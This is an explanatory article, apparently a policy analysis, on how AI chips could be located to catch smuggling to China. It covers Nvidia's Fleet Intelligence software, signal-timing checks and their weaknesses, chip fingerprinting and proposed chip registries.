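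Lost sales in China would be hard to attribute to location checks, because either American or Chinese policy could reduce Nvidia's sales there on its own. Washington restricts what Nvidia may sell in China, and Beijing wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. China reportedly plans to triple its output of AI chips in 2026. Sales in countries such as Malaysia, where buyers can choose between American and Chinese suppliers, would be better evidence of the checks' effect.

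Richard Rudometkin is a vice president at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia systems and has its Asia-Pacific hub in Malaysia. He told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that the new US licence rules were "another hurdle" and that he feared "vilifying an entire region". He complained about the time that licensing takes, but he was willing to adopt Nvidia's location tool if it helped his customers get approval to buy. He speaks for an American seller and not for foreign buyers.

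### How Nvidia changed its position

On a trip to Taiwan in 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." That June, the company stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, because it had concerns after inspecting Megaspeed's data centres.

When Nvidia announced its optional fleet software in December 2025, it presented the product mainly as a way for data centres to find faulty chips and save energy. In the same post, Nvidia said its chips had no "hardware tracking technology", which does not rule out using software to estimate their location.

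Nvidia released the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, for free in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, by early November Nvidia was making cloud companies in the region join a monitoring programme before they could become official partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it will require all "neoclouds" (specialist companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. It said that the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and that its own staff would continue to visit customers' sites.

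Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia has not announced when the requirement will start, which chips it covers or what will happen to a company that refuses. Nvidia also did not give the total number of its chips in use, so the share the software covers is unclear.

Three days later, Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee. Its chairman, Tim Scott, opened by asking whether the country could trust companies like Nvidia with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In Taiwan, Huang had denied that Nvidia's chips were being smuggled, but he told Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He described Fleet Intelligence as a new technology to "help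 detect and prevent chip smuggling".

Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of misleading the public about diversion. He answered, "It was not a lie," and said he had believed that Megaspeed was not diverting chips. He said Nvidia had stopped selling to the company because in-person inspections gave it the impression that "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes".

Under heavy political pressure, Nvidia has conceded that smuggling happens and that software can help to find it. It has not endorsed a legal requirement, and offers only to work with Congress and the administration against smuggling.

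### What Fleet Intelligence checks

It is unclear whether Fleet Intelligence uses signal delay to verify where chips are. The Nvidia official who spoke to Reuters in 2025 said the software would use time delay, and EconoTimes reported in December 2026 that it does. But Nvidia does not mention timing in its announcement of the new requirement, in its launch post or in its user guide.

In those documents, Nvidia describes a program that runs on each server and sends data to the company's cloud service. Once a day, or whenever the customer asks, the chip also signs a record of its configuration. Nvidia's servers compare this record with the expected values and return a pass or a fail. This lets the customer confirm that the chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration, as Nvidia explains in the launch post, but it does not show where the chip is.

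The customer supplies at least part of the location information. Operators sort their machines into "compute zones", which can be data centres, states or countries, and a new machine appears as "Unassigned" until someone chooses its zone. According to the software manual, Nvidia's *Usage*, an operator can overwrite or erase a machine's zone, or disconnect the machine from the service, with a single command. The release notes for Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* list separate location fields for a machine and its zone, so the service may not rely on the operator's label alone. Nvidia could determine the machine's location from reply times, but it could also use the machine's internet address, which is much easier to fake.

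If the service doesn't time the replies, a genuine chip in Shanghai could pass its daily check while its owner lists it as being in Kuala Lumpur. Timing the replies would provide evidence of the chip's location that doesn't depend on the owner's listing.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence can monitor the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but it offers attestation only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. It therefore does not provide the proof of identity that the H100 prototype relied on. Nvidia said in 2025 that it was looking at options for older generations.

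## Would it catch smugglers? Accuracy, evasion and blind spots

No trial on record has tested the H100 prototype or Nvidia's software against a dishonest owner. Any judgement about whether location verification would catch smugglers is therefore based on physics, simulations and what investigators know about smuggling.

Slowing a chip's replies only makes the chip look farther from the landmark server, so a smuggler can't use added delay to fake a nearby location. IAPS points out in a later design document that a virtual private network doesn't help either, because the extra stop adds delay. To get a false pass, a smuggler would have to send the reply faster than the regulator assumed was possible, have another machine answer under the chip's identity, or take control of a landmark server.

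Only tests of maximum distance have this protection, so they are safer for catching smugglers, though cruder, than methods that estimate a chip's position. When a system combines several landmarks to estimate the most likely position, an owner can shift the estimate by slowing some replies more than others. Brass and Aarne cite a 2010 study in which added delay moved the estimate by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection.

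One fast reply to a landmark server is enough to clear a chip, so a single corrupted server could clear many. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring fast replies to two separately run landmarks and by keeping all landmarks out of restricted countries. CSET recommends that a BIS-certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

The landmark should also do the timing. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of the chip company Rambus explains that the operator of a private data centre could impersonate Google's servers and trick a chip that measures its own distance into calculating that it is five milliseconds from one of them. A chip can avoid this by checking the servers' identities, but the problem does not arise if a trusted server does the timing.

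### How fast could the signal have travelled?

In the Osaka example, the Tokyo chip's one-way time of 4.665 milliseconds gave a limit of 933 km at fibre speed and 1,400 km at the speed of light in a vacuum. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so at the higher speed the reply no longer rules out Shanghai.

Exploiting that gap would be very hard. A signal through a perfectly straight fibre from Shanghai would take 6.8 milliseconds, which is too slow. A radio or laser signal in a straight line would take 4.53 milliseconds, leaving about 0.13 milliseconds each way for all the equipment along the route. A satellite link would exceed that margin just by sending the signal to orbit and back. Brass and Aarne also note that switching a signal between fibre and radio or laser adds delay, which might make the attempt unworkable.

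A nearer landmark would remove the doubt. The closest Chinese territory is roughly 1,080 km from Tokyo, so a round trip of less than about seven milliseconds to a server in Tokyo would show that the chip was not in China, even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. A round trip within one city should normally take far less.

Private fibre is a more realistic threat, but only if the regulator's limit contains some slack. A private line avoids the detours and queues of the public internet, yet its signal still travels at 200 km per millisecond. It cannot beat a limit that already assumes a straight fibre. Regulators may have to loosen that limit, however, so that honest chips with ordinary connections can pass. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, calculate how much distance this would let a smuggler hide:

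hidden distance = (slowest reply accepted − fastest honest reply) × 100 km,

with both round-trip times in milliseconds. Gdańsk is about 125 km from the city of Kaliningrad, so 1.25 milliseconds of slack there would hide the whole distance. Brass and Aarne estimate that renting a private line between the two would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, which a company with a large cluster of smuggled chips could afford.

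Rajaraman and colleagues propose reducing the timing slack by building a 5G radio into the chip's package, so that replies no longer pass through the owner's server. In their simulations, the delay of honest replies over ordinary 5G varied by 39 milliseconds, enough to hide a distance of almost 4,000 km. A low-latency version of 5G cut the variation to 2.6 milliseconds, equivalent to 260 km, and every reply relayed from 300 km or more arrived too late. But the simulated network served a single chip and carried no other traffic. The design also needs new hardware, so it would do little for chips already on sale.

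### What a strict limit costs honest owners

If a regulator set the strictest possible limit everywhere, many correctly declared chips would fail. Seoul is about 350 km from China, and basing the limit on the speed of light in a vacuum instead of in fibre would cut the allowed round-trip time there from 3.5 milliseconds to 2.3. Brass and Aarne thought this stricter standard might fail correctly declared chips in more than half of cases.

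Indirect routes cause much of the inaccuracy. Brass and Aarne describe a message from Moscow to New York that could pass through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki before crossing the Atlantic, travelling 11,050 km between cities 7,500 km apart. The connection between Seoul and Shanghai is far worse. Its round trip of 356 milliseconds gives a maximum distance of 35,600 km. No two places on Earth are much more than 20,000 km apart, so the measurement doesn't rule out any location.

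Location estimates are more accurate where networks are good and there are many landmarks. The IAPS design document cites a European study that located computers to within 100 km using 80 landmarks, and similar precision in the United States with 450. The document acknowledges that regulators would have to test accuracy in the countries where they wanted to use the system.

Even a fairly accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if few chips are in the wrong place. Suppose, as a made-up example, that chips were exported to 1,000 sites and smugglers diverted the chips from 10 of them. The test flags nine of those 10 sites, but it also wrongly flags 10% of the other 990 sites, or 99. BIS then has 108 alarms, and only one in 12 is real.

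Repeating the test would help. The IAPS document suggests taking about 20 measurements in a row and keeping the fastest, then running further rounds over hours or days before anyone flags the chip. If 20 of the 99 honest failures came from permanently poor connections and the rest from passing congestion, repetition would eventually clear the other 79 sites. That would leave 29 alarms, nearly a third of them real. If the time limit had no slack, extra attempts would not help a smuggler, because a reply from a chip in China cannot travel faster than light.

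With a looser limit, a relayed chip might pass some of the time, so the regulator has to count failures. Rajaraman and colleagues set their limit so that an honest chip would miss it about once in 1,000 tries, and flagged any chip that missed it at least nine times in its last 1,000 tries. In their simulated results, this rule flagged none of 20 honest chips, 14 of 20 chips relayed over 50 km and all 20 relayed over 100 km. Permanently locking a chip after one failure would have disabled 11 of the 20 honest chips.

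Inspections can show which of the remaining alarms are real. In the invented example, inspectors who visited all 108 flagged sites would uncover nine of the ten diversions, whereas 108 visits chosen at random would uncover about one. Alarms can therefore be useful even if most are false, provided that BIS can pay for the visits. A larger share would be real where diversion is more common. If smugglers had emptied 100 of the 1,000 sites, half of the alarms would be real.

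CSET's researchers compared physical inspections with ping-based checks in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar, Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner. This strongly supports using timing to choose which sites to visit, though the result depends on the researchers' assumptions about how well smugglers can evade the timing checks. Some random visits would still be needed to find sites that pass the test, like the tenth one in the example.

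### Three kinds of opponent

Brass and Aarne classify chip owners who might cheat by how much they would spend and how much they fear discovery. Their "minimally adversarial" owner, such as a US technology company, would spend little and badly wants to avoid getting caught. Almost any check would deter such an owner, even one based on GPS.

A "covertly adversarial" owner, such as an international shell company, will spend a lot of money but wants to stay hidden. Brass and Aarne think timing would probably deter these owners too, because their faked locations would have to be plausible every time. A chip registry would make faking harder still, because to do it reliably the owner would need chips registered within a few hundred kilometres of where it really planned to use them.

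An "openly adversarial" owner, such as a rogue state or its intelligence service, spends heavily and does not care who finds out. The check would not stop a state, but it would make an illicit cluster more expensive to run, and the state's engineers might sometimes make a mistake that revealed its location.

Real smuggling companies do not fully fit the covert group. Erich Grunewald told Transformer that smugglers usually work through a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country, which imports the chips legally. The chips get new labels and go on to China, and the shell company disappears. Such a company needs to avoid discovery only until the chips have left, so the threat of failing a later check may not deter it.

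The check could still shorten the investigation. Rajaraman and colleagues describe a case in which US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals in August 2025 over chip exports that allegedly began in October 2022. Investigators built the case from shipping and payment records. If chips from the first shipments had failed a location check, or never responded to one, BIS could have questioned the suppliers years earlier.

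### Stolen keys and chip fingerprints

Someone who extracts a chip's secret key can defeat the delay check by putting the key in a decoy in Tokyo. The decoy can answer the Tokyo landmark on time while the real chip runs in Shanghai.

Nvidia did not design the H100's attestation system to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access, according to company documentation cited by Tee and Happel. James Petrie told AI Frontiers that the key is on the chip itself, and is very small and difficult to remove. Extracting it would take highly specialised tools. Each chip has its own key, so an attacker with 10,000 chips would have to extract 10,000 keys, unless a design flaw exposed many at once. An ordinary reseller probably couldn't do this, but a government perhaps could.

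The server's main processor is another weak point. Most AI chips cannot run the whole check alone, so in the IAPS design this processor passes messages between the chip and the landmark. The processor must not be able to copy the chip's key or use it remotely.

Retired chips need protection too. Maarten Bron of Keysight, a test-equipment company, told Semiconductor Engineering that someone who recovered identity data from discarded hardware could in theory use it to give another processor a false identity. A registry would therefore have to cancel the identities of chips that leave service.

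Stronger physical protection is possible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a sealed enclosure around the chip and a security processor, which could destroy the chip if anyone tried to extract the key. Once engineers had developed the design, manufacturers would need about a year to produce the enclosures and fit them to existing chips.

Tee and Happel propose replacing the stored key with a fingerprint based on the tiny differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same model. Their program makes many parts of the chip race to read and increase a shared counter, and it records the order in which they reach it, which varies from chip to chip. A random number, called a seed, changes which parts race and how long they wait, so a fingerprint made with one seed is useless for answering another. Before sale, each chip would be registered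 by recording its fingerprints for many seeds. The landmark would later send an unused seed from the record, compare the chip's answer with the recorded fingerprint and time the reply.

Researchers tested the program on 24 rented H200 chips, running it 10 times with each of two seeds on every chip. For each seed, eight runs served as the stored record and the other two as the check. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. Using the better match of two runs raised this to 100%, though the sample was small enough that the true rate could be about 98.5%.

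This result is promising for 24 chips, but a real system would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands. Tee and Happel also do not yet know whether a fingerprint survives transport, ageing and temperature changes, or whether an attacker could simulate a chip well enough to forge its fingerprint. Registration could be slow, because daily checks for five years would use more than 1,800 seeds, and recording each eight times, as in the experiment, would take about 12 hours per chip.

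Timing is the most serious difficulty. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so a 1% variation amounts to 29 milliseconds, or 2,900 km of possible distance. An owner who could run the program 1% faster could hide the same distance. Asking for the fingerprint separately from a quick signed reply would not solve this, because a decoy with a stolen key could send the quick reply and leave the fingerprint to the real chip. The program would have to become much faster, or its running time almost perfectly constant, before it could replace the key in a location check.

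### Chips that never answer

Signal timing cannot locate chips in transit, when smugglers usually divert them, or chips in storage, where very large numbers can be hidden. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to mainland China. Landmark servers could not have detected this stockpile, although it is not in itself evidence of smuggling, because the United States has licensed some H200 sales to China.

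Chips already in China are a separate problem. The March 2026 text of the Chip Security Act, which Rehman quotes, covers chips when someone exports, re-exports or transfers them, so it would not apply to a smuggled chip that stays where it is. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The owners of these chips have no reason to install an update that would reveal their location. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech* reports that Nvidia's tool still offers no attestation on older chips such as the H200, which have fewer security features than Blackwell chips. Even legitimate owners of older chips may therefore have to wait for an update.

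Some lawful data centres keep their computers off the internet for security. CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the Act, notes that the bill allows periodic on-site audits for these facilities. The exception is reasonable, but a dishonest owner could use it to replace continuous checks with occasional visits.

A missing reply is weak evidence of smuggling by itself, because chips that haven't been smuggled also break down, lose their connection or go out of service. Without a chip registry, BIS would not know which replies were missing. The registry would have to list every chip that should reply, and owners would have to report when they resold, retired or disconnected one. BIS would then have a reason to investigate if a chip failed to reply without explanation. CSET recommends making a single body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even if the chip changes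 hands several times.

Failing to answer must also carry a penalty. An established cloud company would have a strong reason to reply if BIS could refuse its next export licence. That threat would mean little to a shell company that has already vanished, so BIS would have to pursue the people behind it or the reseller that supplied it.

The alternative is to make the chip's operation depend on passing the check. Rajaraman and colleagues propose "execution leases", short-lived permissions that a chip receives each time it passes. When a lease expires, the chip stops computing until it passes again. This would work even if the owner had disappeared, provided that nobody could disable the mechanism. But it would also let an outsider stop a customer's chips, which is Nvidia's objection to a kill switch.

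### Chips that stay where they should

A Chinese company can also rent time on advanced chips that stay in another country. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The chip's replies to a landmark would be the same in both cases.

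The IAPS design document does not cover such rentals. Avellar and Grunewald suggest other checks for them, including investigating more closely who owns a customer and auditing how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer. If location verification made smuggling harder, some Chinese companies would probably rent more chips abroad, making these customer checks more important.
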